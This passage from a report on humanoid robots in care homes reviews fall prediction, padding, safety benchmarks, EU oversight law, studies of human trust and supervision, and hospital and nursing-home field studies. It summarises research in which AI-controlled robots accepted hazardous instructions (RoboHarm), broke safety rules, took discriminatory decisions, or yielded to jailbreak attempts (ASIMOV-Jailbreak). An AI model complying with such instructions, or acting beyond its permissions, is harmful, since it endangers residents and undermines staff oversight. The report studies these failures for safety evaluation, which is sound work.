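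In simulation, the predictor gave 0.41 seconds' warning, too little for a frail person to move away. It wrongly predicted a fall in 0.06% of stable states. Because it runs 50 times a second, that rate would produce over 100 false alarms an hour. The simulated robot was under constant disturbance, so ordinary walking should produce far fewer, and gentle pushes on the real robot produced none. Still, each false alarm would make a stable robot drop to the floor.

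### Softer and lighter bodies

Padding does not depend on a prediction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, covered a 42-kilogram humanoid with a material that is soft in normal use and stiffens within a millisecond on impact. The team came from the National University of Singapore, ETH Zürich and EngineAI, a robot maker. Without padding, the robot was seriously damaged after one or two hard falls. With it, the robot withstood more than 30 in a row, including falls after a power cut.

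The researchers also measured the pressure the robot put on what it hit. When they pushed the robot over, the padding reduced the highest pressure on the floor from 122.8 to 71.6 megapascals. When its arm struck a punching bag, the highest pressure fell from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals. These measurements on a physical robot suggest that the padding would also reduce the pressure on a person. But a punching bag has no ribs or hips, and the team did not compare the results with any human injury limit. They also have not tested how the material ages.

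A robot half as heavy and just as tall releases half the energy when it falls. In the earlier example, that would still leave about 290 joules, far too much to rely on lightness alone. Padding and lower weight make injuries less severe but do not stop the robot from falling on someone.

### Agility's Digit 5

In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, a legged humanoid designed to work near people without the barriers that earlier models required. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Digit 5 uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, stops or sits down if necessary, and gives visible and audible signals before it moves. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes the robot dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

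Kneeling is a promising way to stop a walking robot. The Siemens robot ends its stop on its feet and has to keep balancing, but a robot that kneels low enough to rest without power can switch off its motors, which would complete a category 1 stop. It still has to control its descent, which takes time.

After the problem with the external controller, Agility put a safety controller inside Digit and added a category 1 stop. *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (Automation World) reports that the onboard controller supports safety functions at performance level d. Digit 5 will use an NVIDIA safety computer to detect people. NVIDIA also offers partners a laboratory that helps them prepare for outside certification, though this preparation is not itself certification (NVIDIA, 2026). *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026)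 reports that a portable control from FORT Robotics will let a person nearby stop the robot, and that shipments should begin in 2027.

In the McKinsey interview *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility says it has solved the problem of working safely near people. It has not published the figures that would show this, such as how often Digit 5 fails to detect a person, how long it takes to kneel, or how often it falls while doing so. The company's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, but those were earlier models. Even if those hours included no dangerous failures, they would show only that such failures happen less than about once in 22,000 hours. To demonstrate level d from experience alone, Agility would need around three million hours without a dangerous failure.

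The company is more cautious about places like care homes. It describes Digit 5 as an industrial robot that keeps a safe distance from people, and accepts that robots serving the public will need much more advanced technology and much stronger evidence.

Others want to change how makers reach the required reliability. Sharif (2026), in *Rethinking robotic safety*, argues for replacing expensive safety-rated sensors with several cheap sensors of different types, and for predictable software that keeps control if the AI makes a mistake. His company, 3Laws, sells safety software. The principle is sound, and duplicated parts already count towards the required reliability under ISO 13849-1. But bright sunlight at the end of a corridor could blind several cameras at once, and more sensors do not help a robot that has detected the resident but cannot stop in time.

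### Putting the robot on wheels

A broad wheeled base removes the fail-passive gap for movement. The robot can use the same contactors as the ordinary Siemens example, and engineers can calculate a failure rate for the entire chain. That rate is not zero, but it is very small and an independent body can check it. No legged design has an equivalent. In *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026), falling onto a person was the most common of 12 accident types, accounting for 18 of 126 recorded events. A stable base should prevent most of these falls, but not the 15 recorded blows from an arm or torso.

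The maker would still have to test the wheeled base with the arms stretched out, a full tray in the hands and a resident pulling on one side. That is ordinary engineering for a robot that carries trays. Helping someone stand remains difficult even for a robot on wheels. Arm brakes that hold the resident up when the power fails may also trap her, so staff need a way to release her by hand.

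## Tests of the AI models that choose the robot's actions

A humanoid with good brakes, padding and balance can still give medicine to the wrong resident. Suppose a nurse tells the robot to take heart tablets to Anna, and two residents have that name. If the foundation model picks the wrong Anna, the robot may still approach slowly, stop at a safe distance and hold out the cup gently. No safety function would intervene, because every part of the machine is working. Researchers therefore have to test the model that chooses the robot's actions, since that is where the mistake occurs.

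### What ASIMOV-2.0 found in 2025

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark, or fixed set of test items for comparing models. The team used AI models to generate written scenarios, pictures and short videos from injury reports by American emergency departments and from typical limits on what robots can handle. People then supplied the correct answers, and the team discarded items on which these people disagreed too much.

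| Part | Material | What the model had to do | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 319 written scenarios | Name the likeliest injury and its severity, then judge how a proposed action would change the risk | Share of multiple-choice answers that matched people's answers |
| Video | 287 generated clips | Recognise the danger and give the last moment at which a humanoid could have prevented the injury | Share of correct answers, and the timing error in seconds |
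| Constraints | 164 pictures, each with a rule such as a weight limit | Point to objects the robot could handle under the rule | A violation if any point landed on a forbidden object |

In one written scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the proposed action is to alert her. The best models of the time, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, correctly named the most likely injury in 92.3% of scenarios on average. They were worse at judging actions, with a top score of about 74% for predicting an action's effect. Every model family did worse on video than on text. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the last moment for intervening to within half a second in only 56% of clips.

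The models did worst on the constraints part, where each broke the rules between 38.6% and 75% of the time. They had the most trouble with limits on the robot's gripper.

Those percentages do not predict how often a working robot would exceed its limits. Every picture contained at least one forbidden object, and a single stray point counted as a violation, but a model that pointed at nothing would have had a perfect score. The weakness was also fairly easy to correct with training. After Jindal and colleagues trained a Google robotics model on 200 extra examples, it broke fewer rules than any other model they tested.

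### Gemini Robotics 2 and its successors

Google released Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. One of its models, ER 2, plans the task and talks to people, and a separate action model moves the robot. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) gives safety scores copied from Google's charts.

| Model | Followed safety instructions | Human proximity test (1 metre) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 (April 2026) | 47.2% | 51.1% |
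| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (July 2026) | 97.9% | 93.0% |

ER 2 therefore failed to follow safety instructions 2.1% of the time, compared with violation rates of at least 38.6% in 2025. The improvement is large, though the comparison is rough because the tests may differ. Although ER 1.6 was built for robots, it did much worse on robot safety than two general-purpose models.

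The proximity score should be interpreted more cautiously because a single percentage doesn't separate missed people from false alarms, and missing a person is far more dangerous. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model stopped a humanoid when someone came near and resumed work once the area was clear. But when ER 2 had to pinpoint when an event occurred in a video, it was off by 0.96 seconds on average. A visitor walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 1.5 metres in that time. The live version also accepts only one camera image per second, according to Utomo, whereas the light curtain in the Siemens test cell detected a person in 11 milliseconds. A model like this can make a robot more cautious, but it should not replace a safety-rated scanner.

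Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which describes the earlier version 1.5, calls stopping for people a research feature and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses, such as healthcare, and any work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. That would rule out helping a resident stand, and perhaps carrying hot soup.

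Google also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a test whose tasks are closer to care work than pointing at pictures is. It measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Google published the scores in a separate technical report, not in the launch announcement.

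A robot that plans well may still fail at the physical task. With Gemini Robotics 2, the Apollo 2 humanoid succeeded in 76.3% of attempts to pick something up from a shelf, 68.4% from a table and 45.7% from the floor. One of the better reasons to buy a humanoid is to have it pick up things a resident drops, such as glasses, but on these figures the robot would fail more than half the time. Google deserves credit for publishing its results. Utomo found no success rates for individual tasks from Figure, Tesla or Unitree.

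Google released Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports a 96% success rate in a pilot at Mercedes-Benz, where the robot picked and packed parts. That is much higher than July's figures, but a factory is an easier setting than a care home, and four failures in 100 would still be too many for handing out medicine.

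### Discrimination and dangerous instructions

A robot can obey every physical limit and still treat people unfairly. In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes* (2022), Hundt and colleagues had a simulated robot choose between blocks with photographs of faces on them. When they told it to pick the "criminal", it chose Black men about 10% more often than white men. The robot should have done nothing, since a face cannot show whether someone is a criminal.

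In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025), Hundt, Azeem and colleagues later tested language models on decisions that a service robot might face, such as how close to stand to someone or whom to rescue first. They found that models labelled "mute" people as untrustworthy but did not label able-bodied people that way. Models also agreed to dangerous instructions, including taking away people's mobility aids. A care-home robot that removed a resident's walking frame could cause a fall without touching the resident.

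RoboHarm, a newer test that the group Robocurve published in September 2026, gave three current AI systems control of real two-armed robots. It told the systems, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to do five deliberately hazardous tasks. They explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task, according to Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026). If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, that model refused that task every time, and the other 280 trials produced two refusals. The arms did not necessarily do something harmful in the 278 trials without a refusal, because a robot can also fail or stop without refusing.

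Google's results look much better. It reported that on ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a benchmark it released in November, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of attempts to make it abandon its safety rules. The two findings concern different models and tests, so they do not contradict each other. Still, one attempt in 200 succeeded, and someone who wants to misuse a robot can keep trying.

Care homes will mostly face less obvious cases. A resident with dementia might politely ask the robot to throw away her walking frame because she believes she no longer needs it. Obeying would be dangerous, even though the request comes from the person the robot serves.

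There is less evidence on discrimination than on other safety problems. ASIMOV-2.0 does not measure it, and an average score can hide it. A robot that detects 93% of people overall might miss far more than 7% of those who sit in wheelchairs or have fallen to the floor. A care home could check for some forms of discrimination by repeating a request and changing only the resident's name, accent or disability.

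### EmbodiedGovBench: can people keep the robot under control?

Most robot benchmarks measure whether the robot finishes its task. In *EmbodiedGovBench*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) argue that this doesn't distinguish what a robot is able to do from what it is permitted to do. For example, a robot could deliver a tray successfully but break a rule by taking a shortcut through a private bedroom. Their benchmark has seven dimensions.

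| Dimension | Example of a measurement | What could go wrong in the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | How often the robot uses an ability it has no permission to use | It opens a locked medicine cupboard |
| Worsening conditions | Time taken to detect the problem | It carries on with the meal round after losing track of its position |
| Recovery | Number of unsafe attempts to recover | It drops a cup and reaches across a resident to get it |
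| Rules in a new setting | How often a rule stops working after a move | Rules written for one home fail in another |
| Updates | How often staff must restore the old version | New speech software breaks the link to the medicine schedule |
| Human override | Time from the robot's request for help to a person's intervention | A nurse cannot make the robot let go in time |
| Records | Whether they show who asked for an action, who carried it out and which rule applied | Nobody can explain why it woke a resident at 3 a.m. |

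In each test, the researchers disturb an ordinary task, for example by changing a permission or replacing a software version. They then score both the outcome and the record of what the robot did. The benchmark covers single robots and fleets.

The benchmark from Qin and colleagues measures control, which is closer to what a regulator needs to know than a task score. A robot can do well on ASIMOV-2.0 and still ignore a nurse's override or leave no usable record. Qin and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure control as routinely as task success. They offer the benchmark as an initial protocol, but someone still has to decide what score is good enough for a care home.

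The benchmark is part of a research programme in which the same group designs robot software made of separate skills, each with its own permissions, and the tests suit software of this kind. A robot whose movements all come from a single neural network would probably be harder to test, because it has no separate skills to permit or block.

### How many mistakes could a ward tolerate?

The robot in Rachman and colleagues' example makes 100 mistakes a day at 99% accuracy. What a ward can tolerate depends on how many of these hurt someone:

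injuries per year = movements per day × 365 × error rate × share of mistakes that injure

Nobody has good data for the last term, so the table assumes that one mistake in 1,000 causes an injury. It also shows 32,850 medicine reminders a year, for a ward of 30 residents who each need three a day.

| Accuracy | Mistakes per day in 10,000 movements | Injuries | Wrong reminders per year |
|---|---|---|---|
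| 99% | 100 | About 37 a year | About 329 |
| 99.9% | 10 | About 4 a year | About 33 |
| 99.99% | 1 | One in about 3 years | About 3 |
| 99.999% | 1 every 10 days | One in about 27 years | One in about 3 years |

If about one mistake in 1,000 caused an injury and the ward would accept one injury in ten years, the robot would need an accuracy of about 99.997%, or roughly one mistake every four days. A limit of one wrong reminder a year would require almost the same accuracy. If one mistake in 100 caused an injury, the robot could make only a tenth as many mistakes.

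Nurses make mistakes with medicine too, so a fair standard would start from the care home's existing error rate. A robot should probably do better than the staff before it takes over, because a tired nurse usually makes a mistake once, while a fault in a model can repeat the same mistake every day in every home that uses it.

Current benchmarks are far too small to demonstrate this level of reliability. By a standard statistical rule, n answers without a mistake show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 3/n. A perfect score on all 319 ASIMOV-2.0 injury scenarios would therefore only show an error rate below about 0.9%. To show that the ward would have at most one wrong reminder a year, the robot would have to give about 98,500 reminders without a mistake. That would take three years in one ward, or one month in 36 wards.

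Mistakes are more likely in longer tasks. ER 2 can manage tasks with hundreds of decisions. If a task had 200 decisions and each was 99% reliable, the robot would complete it without a mistake only 13% of the time. It can correct itself, but only if it notices the mistake. In 82.4% of cases in Google's tests, ER 2 correctly judged from video whether a task had succeeded.

A ward can tolerate more of a robot's mistakes if they do less harm. A robot that reminds a resident to take medicine from a box a nurse has checked is much safer than one that chooses the tablets. The ward can also require the robot to confirm a resident's identity in two independent ways, such as by face and wristband. If each check wrongly accepted one person in 100 and the errors were unrelated, both would wrongly accept only one person in 10,000.

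### Security, records and updates

These calculations assume that mistakes are accidental, but an intruder could deliberately make the robot act wrongly. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots built on foundation models. They sort the risks into four layers: the model, the robot itself, the outside services that support it, and the wider effects on accountability and public trust. A problem in one layer can cause harm in another. For example, a compromised cloud service can make the robot move unsafely beside a bed.

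A cyberattack on a care home's robot could make it move dangerously, give false reminders or stop working when a resident needs it. The attack could also expose residents' identities, their daily habits and camera footage from their bedrooms. An attack on the maker's systems could simultaneously affect every home that uses the robot. Gong and colleagues found that earlier reviews paid less attention to privacy than to attacks and defences.

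Privacy is a problem even without an intruder. According to Utomo, Google requires users of these models to notify identifiable people and get their consent before those people are around the robot. This is practical in a laboratory but much harder in a care home, which has visitors and some residents who cannot consent.

Updates matter for safety and security alike. Google planned to shut down ER 1.6 on 31 August 2026, about four months after releasing it. A home whose robot depended on that model would have had to accept a different one, and the old test results would no longer have applied. A regulator that wanted to investigate an accident or stop a faulty update would need at least:

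- the exact version of every model and safety setting on each robot, with the date of each change
- the name of the person or company that approved each update, and proof that the robot installed the approved version unaltered
- the results of tests repeated after the update and before the robot returned to residents
- a way to restore the previous version quickly, on one robot or all of them
- a log of instructions, chosen actions, remote connections and human overrides, with a copy outside the robot that an intruder cannot alter

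The EU Machinery Regulation already requires some of this, including keeping data on safety-related decisions for a year. But software that chooses which resident to remind may not count as part of a safety function. The law might then not require a record of the software choosing the wrong resident, although an investigator may need that record.

### What a benchmark cannot show about one robot in one building

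A benchmark score applies to one version of a model, not to the complete robot that a care home receives. Eide and Holt (2026), whose company proposes a scheme for turning test results into permission for robots to work, point out in *ARC* that model tests leave out sensor errors, imprecise motors and shifts that last for hours. A model can also score well and then fail in a situation unlike any in the test.

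Eide and Holt give the example of a resident who says "Give me my insulin." The robot should decline kindly, call a nurse and record the request. They claim that ASIMOV-2.0 shows models failing at this more than 30% of the time. That claim goes well beyond the evidence, because the figure comes from a test in which models pointed at objects in pictures, and the test included no requests for medicine.

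Even a realistic simulation can miss a serious problem. *LEASH* (2026) tested a safeguard for robots controlled by general-purpose AI models. The researchers ran GPT-6 Luna in simulation but kept it out of the main tests on a real arm, because it had moved the arm unpredictably in preliminary trials and they wanted to protect the robot and its operators. That was the right decision, but the results on the real arm therefore leave out the model that had worried them most.

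Each care home also presents its own difficulties. For example, two residents may share a surname, and a third may answer to any name. No public benchmark contains these details. The care home and the manufacturer can work together to test how the model handles them, with staff standing in for residents and medicine cups left empty. They can repeat the tests whenever the model changes or a new resident moves in.

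## Studies of people supervising and trusting robots

If tests cannot rule out that a robot will offer Anna the wrong tablets, a person can watch it, and European law relies partly on such supervision. Experiments suggest that people can catch slow, visible mistakes, but they often trust machines too much, and nobody can react quickly enough to stop a fall.

### What EU law expects of a supervisor

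A humanoid robot that delivers meals in a care home by itself is probably "autonomous mobile machinery" under the EU Machinery Regulation. According to the text on EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's law database, such a machine must have, "where relevant", a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor, who can order the robot to stop, start or move to a safe position. The robot must not be able to operate when this function is inactive.

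The supervisor may give these orders only while they can see the robot's working area, directly or on a screen. Read literally, this rule blocks even a remote stop if the camera fails, so the home also needs an emergency stop within reach of someone nearby. The rule also implies a camera view into any bedroom where the robot works.

The Regulation describes this surveillance as "non permanent", and the robot must perform its safety functions by itself even when a supervisor gives it an order. Mahler points out that the Regulation does not specify when a person must supervise or how to staff the role, so a home could arguably comply with a working screen that nobody is watching.

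Article 14 of the AI Act is more demanding. Since the 2026 amendment it reaches safety systems in machinery only through the Commission's planned delegated act, but it will still apply directly to other high-risk software, such as emotion recognition. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

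- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that oversight is meant especially for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, such as risk management, accuracy and robustness. A manufacturer therefore can't use a supervisor as an excuse for a poorly tested robot.

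A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance without their active involvement. At least two competent people must confirm each match before the deployer acts on it. If a robot picked out residents by face in a busy dining room, this rule could make automatic medicine reminders pointless. The rule should not apply when a robot confirms the identity of a resident who has come forward.

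### Four ways to involve a person

"Human oversight" can refer to four quite different arrangements, and each depends on something different.

| Arrangement | In the care home | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | A nurse confirms the name and medicine before the robot speaks | The nurse checking properly every time |
| A person watches and can stop the robot | A care worker follows the meal round on a screen | The care worker noticing the danger in time |
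| A remote operator takes over on request | The robot cannot tell which Anna to remind and calls for help | The robot recognising that it needs help |
| Staff review records afterwards | The manager goes through the week's log | Complete records, and mistakes that did no serious harm before the review |

### Do people question a robot that has made mistakes?

In the best-known experiment on over-trust, held at Georgia Tech, Paul Robinette and colleagues asked 42 volunteers, mostly students, to follow an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room (Georgia Tech, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, 2016). A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles, and for several others it stopped and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

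The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway the volunteers had entered through. The volunteers followed the robot even when it had performed badly earlier. They questioned it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

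The volunteers were mostly students in an unfamiliar emergency, and they could reasonably assume that an emergency robot knew about exits they had not seen. The researchers suspected that the volunteers, under time pressure, came to see the robot as an authority figure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

Later results are more mixed. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) used a simulated building in which the robot and a crowd went different ways. People were more likely to follow the robot if it explained itself. But in a simulation described in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), most people followed the crowd. Over-trust therefore seems to depend on the situation, including what other people are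 doing.

A robot's attentive manner can also lead people to overlook poor performance. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 80 students searched for coded cubes with a robot dog. The dog either found useful cubes or made frequent mistakes, and it either followed the student attentively or kept its distance. Students trusted an attentive dog that searched badly about as much as one that searched well. When the dog kept its distance, poor searching reduced their trust substantially.

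The guide robot and the dog were not humanoids. Liu and colleagues argue that a human-like body leads people to assume understanding and social skill that the robot may lack. The problem could therefore be worse with a humanoid, but these experiments cannot confirm that.

### Older people, medicine and mistakes

*Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of a medicine reminder. In the study, 176 adults with an average age of 41 watched videos in which a talking robot told a fictional user to take medicine at 4 p.m., but the user remembered 5 p.m. When asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 participants chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered one.

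Following the robot can be reasonable, because an electronic schedule is often more reliable than memory. But participants often followed it even when they suspected a malfunction or thought someone had changed the settings, which is more worrying. When a version of the robot explained itself and showed its records, only 22% of participants blamed the user's memory, compared with 50% when the robot gave no explanation. The explanation and records did not significantly change participants' decisions.

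*Do Mistakes Matter?* (Wald, Puthuveetil and Erickson, 2024) describes a test of a feeding robot with nine residents of an independent living facility, whose average age was 82. After three attempts without errors, the researchers had the robot make mistakes, such as tilting the spoon away from the mouth or flinging food. The residents' trust did not change significantly, but among ten younger adults at a university, trust in the feeding robot fell and stayed lower.

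The study had nine older participants, too few to show that older people forgive robots. None of the nine had used a robot before, whereas half of the younger group had, so experience may explain the difference just as well as age. The older participants also tended to judge the robot on matters such as cost and ethics, which had little to do with whether it delivered the spoon.

By contrast, a review, *Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Robotics in Healthcare Services*, describes a study in which older adults liked a warm, friendly robot but trusted it significantly less after it made a medication error. Its friendliness did not reduce the loss of trust. People may excuse a spilled spoonful more readily than a wrong tablet, which would be reassuring, but only for mistakes that the resident notices.

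### When staff approve every action

Evidence on AI advice, though not from robots, suggests that asking a nurse to approve each reminder is not a strong safeguard, even though nurses know more about medicine than residents do. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study, the participants were mostly nurses and accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although on average they trusted them less than the correct ones. The problem is not universal, as the same article cites a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice.

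*Augmentation or erosion?* gives figures from an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

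A ward robot that gives 90 reminders a day at 99% accuracy would give about 329 wrong reminders a year. If nurses had to approve each reminder and approved half of the wrong ones, about 165 would reach residents. At 20 seconds per reminder, this would take a nurse half an hour a day. Approving all 10,000 of the robot's daily movements at five seconds each would take nearly 14 hours, so approval is practical only for a few important actions.

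As robots become more accurate, nurses may find it harder to notice their errors. At 99.99% accuracy, a nurse would approve about 10,000 correct reminders for each wrong one. If ten correct suggestions were enough to gain radiologists' trust, months of correct reminders will probably lead a nurse to approve them without checking. The check would work better if she had to enter the resident's name and medicine herself before seeing the robot's proposal.

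### How many robots can one person supervise?

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can handle the "fan-out". A common estimate is:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to help it. If each robot can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs three minutes of help, one person can supervise 30 / 3 + 1 = 11 robots. After helping one robot, the supervisor has 30 minutes before that robot needs help again, which is enough to spend three minutes on each of the other ten.

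The estimate of 11 robots assumes that their requests never overlap. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of more than six minutes with 11 robots. Even with four, the average wait is about one minute. The supervisor also has to work out what is happening each time. If that adds one minute to each interaction, the estimate falls from 11 robots to eight.

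Fan-out measures how much work a supervisor can get through, but it sets no deadline for responding to any single event. A long wait may be acceptable when a robot has stopped in an empty corridor, but not when it is holding a resident halfway out of her chair.

In a fall, a supervisor would stop the robot too late, even with only one robot to watch. A person watching closely with a finger on the button needs about a quarter of a second to press it, and the robot in the Siemens test cell needed at least another 0.3 seconds to stop. The total of about 0.55 seconds is longer than the 0.41 seconds of warning from SafeFall's predictor.

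Real supervisors are slower because they aren't always looking. People who watch for rare events begin to miss more of them within about half an hour. Drivers of partly automated cars usually need a few seconds to take over after a warning, even though they are already in the driving seat. A remote operator who has been handling another robot must understand a different room and resident before intervening.

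Takeover on request can also fail because a robot that doesn't detect its mistake won't ask for help. Qin and colleagues therefore propose measuring whether the robot asks for review at the right moments.

### Remote control in homes and care

1X's home humanoid NEO is the best-known case of teleoperation in private homes. When the company opened orders in October 2025, it planned to have its own staff control NEO remotely for chores the robot had not yet learned. Owners would approve the sessions and could put rooms off limits or have the software blur people in the video.

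These controls suit someone who owns the robot and lives alone. In a care home, a manager might approve the session, but the camera films the resident. Blurring her would also hide what the operator needs to see to help her stand. Visitors may include children, and Ingold notes that an American privacy rule requires parental consent for passive data collection from children under 13. That consent is hard to arrange when a robot cannot reliably tell a child's face from an adult's.

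The Machinery Regulation treats a person who steers the robot remotely as a "driver", whereas a supervisor may give only limited orders. The same employee could change from one role to the other by picking up the controls. EUR-Lex gives several requirements for remote-controlled machines:

- The driver must be able to see well enough to operate the machine without endangering anyone.
- The machine must respond only to the intended control units.
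- It must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if a safety-related part develops a fault, or if the control signal does not arrive within a set time.

For a walking robot that is supporting someone, an immediate stop would itself be dangerous.

Delay matters even when the connection works. At 0.5 metres per second, a robot's hand moves 10 centimetres during a delay of 0.2 seconds, and about 12 more while the operator reacts. This is manageable when the robot is picking up glasses from the floor but risky when its hand is under a resident's arm. Training can help operators move slowly and anticipate the delay, but the Regulation does not require them to be qualified.

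Remote control is a weak form of oversight. An operator can rescue a robot that is stuck or confused, but someone else has to catch the mistakes the operator makes while steering. A nurse in the room with a stop button would be a check on both the robot and its operator.

### Which hazards a supervisor can prevent

The time a person has to act is the best guide to whether a care home can rely on them. The times below are rough and assume a robot working at ordinary speed.

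| Hazard | Time to act | What a person can do | What the design must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A walking robot falls on a resident | Under half a second | Almost nothing | Use a stable base, or get down safely without help |
| A visitor steps out one metre ahead | Under half a second | Almost nothing | Detect people and slow down near doors |
| The robot pulls too hard while helping someone stand | Perhaps a second or two | A carer beside the resident may limit the harm | Limit force and allow release by hand |
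| The robot offers medicine to the wrong resident | Several seconds | A nurse nearby can stop it if she checks the name | Confirm identity in two independent ways |
| A resident asks the robot to throw away her walking frame | Seconds to minutes | Staff can refuse the request | Block the action and call staff |
| Stumbles become more common after an update | Days | A manager can find the pattern in the records | Keep complete logs and allow a return to the old version |

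A care home can test its supervisors by planting harmless mistakes, such as a reminder with the wrong name or an empty medicine cup. It should record how many they catch and how long they take. If they catch all of 30 planted mistakes, the home can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about one in ten of that kind. The tests should come without warning, late in a shift as well as early, because a supervisor who expects a mistake is much more likely to notice it.

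## Field studies and surveys in hospitals and care homes

The robots that have been used around patients the longest are wheeled machines that deliver medicine in hospitals, and sensors and lifting aids in Japanese nursing homes. Human-shaped robots have been used in care for much less time, mostly to talk to residents. Anyone predicting how a humanoid would perform on a meal round therefore has to reason from other machines.

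### Delivery robots in hospitals

Moxi, a wheeled robot with one arm, carries medicines, laboratory samples and supplies in more than 25 American hospitals. According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), Moxi's maker, Diligent Robotics, counted over 1.25 million deliveries in three years. These deliveries are routine work, averaging about 46 a day per hospital if 25 hospitals used Moxi throughout.

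The total is good evidence that a wheeled robot can navigate busy corridors, but weaker evidence of safety, because a count of deliveries leaves out failed trips, rescues by staff and collisions. *Collaborative Robotics, Mobile Platforms, and Total Laboratory Automation in Clinical Diagnostics* advises laboratories to treat the reported benefits of mobile robots cautiously, since the evidence often comes from pilots or vendors. Moxi has also dealt mainly with staff, and bringing pillows or water to patients was still a plan when Elevator World published *Moxi Autonomous Robot Completes 1 Million Deliveries*.

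Delivery robots can also shift work from one person to another. *Use of Robots in Critical Care* describes TUG, a robotic medicine cart that cut the average time between a pharmacy receiving an order and sending it out by 29.6%. The hospital saved an estimated $14,100 a year, but nurses disliked having to sort and store medicines that technicians used to put away. Something similar could happen if robots delivered meal trays, because staff would still have to do the other things a care worker does when bringing lunch, such as opening the yoghurt and noticing that a resident hasn't touched her breakfast.

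*An Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant* covers a mix of tasks closer to a humanoid's, including making deliveries and measuring vital signs. Patients waited a long time because the robot moved slowly and sometimes needed several attempts. Nurses accepted the delay for simple deliveries, but medicine required a more careful balance between speed and reliability. Nurses also had to give the robot each task.

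*An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* notes that researchers have tested few hospital assistance robots in the field for long periods. Its examples include a 125-day pilot of medicine deliveries on two wards and a deployment of two and a half months during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japan has unusually good data on care robots because its government subsidises them and researchers survey the homes that buy them. The official definition covers machines that sense something, make a decision and act on it, so a bed sensor that alerts staff when a resident gets up can count as a robot.

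In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) analysed 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. About 26% had at least one robot. Monitoring robots were the most common (14.9% of homes), followed by aids for moving residents (7.7%), mobility robots that help residents walk, bathe or use the toilet (5.3%) and communication robots (2.8%).

Directly comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading, because the homes that bought robots were larger and more often had a personnel manager. The researchers therefore used differences in subsidies between prefectures. Some prefectures planned to subsidise about one robot per nursing home and others none, apparently for reasons unrelated to local staff shortages. If homes in prefectures with larger subsidies had both more robots and more staff, the robots were probably the reason for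 the extra staff, provided that the subsidies affected staffing only through the robots.

*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025) studied 265 homes that answered surveys in both 2020 and 2022, according to I Advance Senior Care's *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes Correlates with Higher Employee*. The researchers give further results in a summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank.

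| | Eggleston and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
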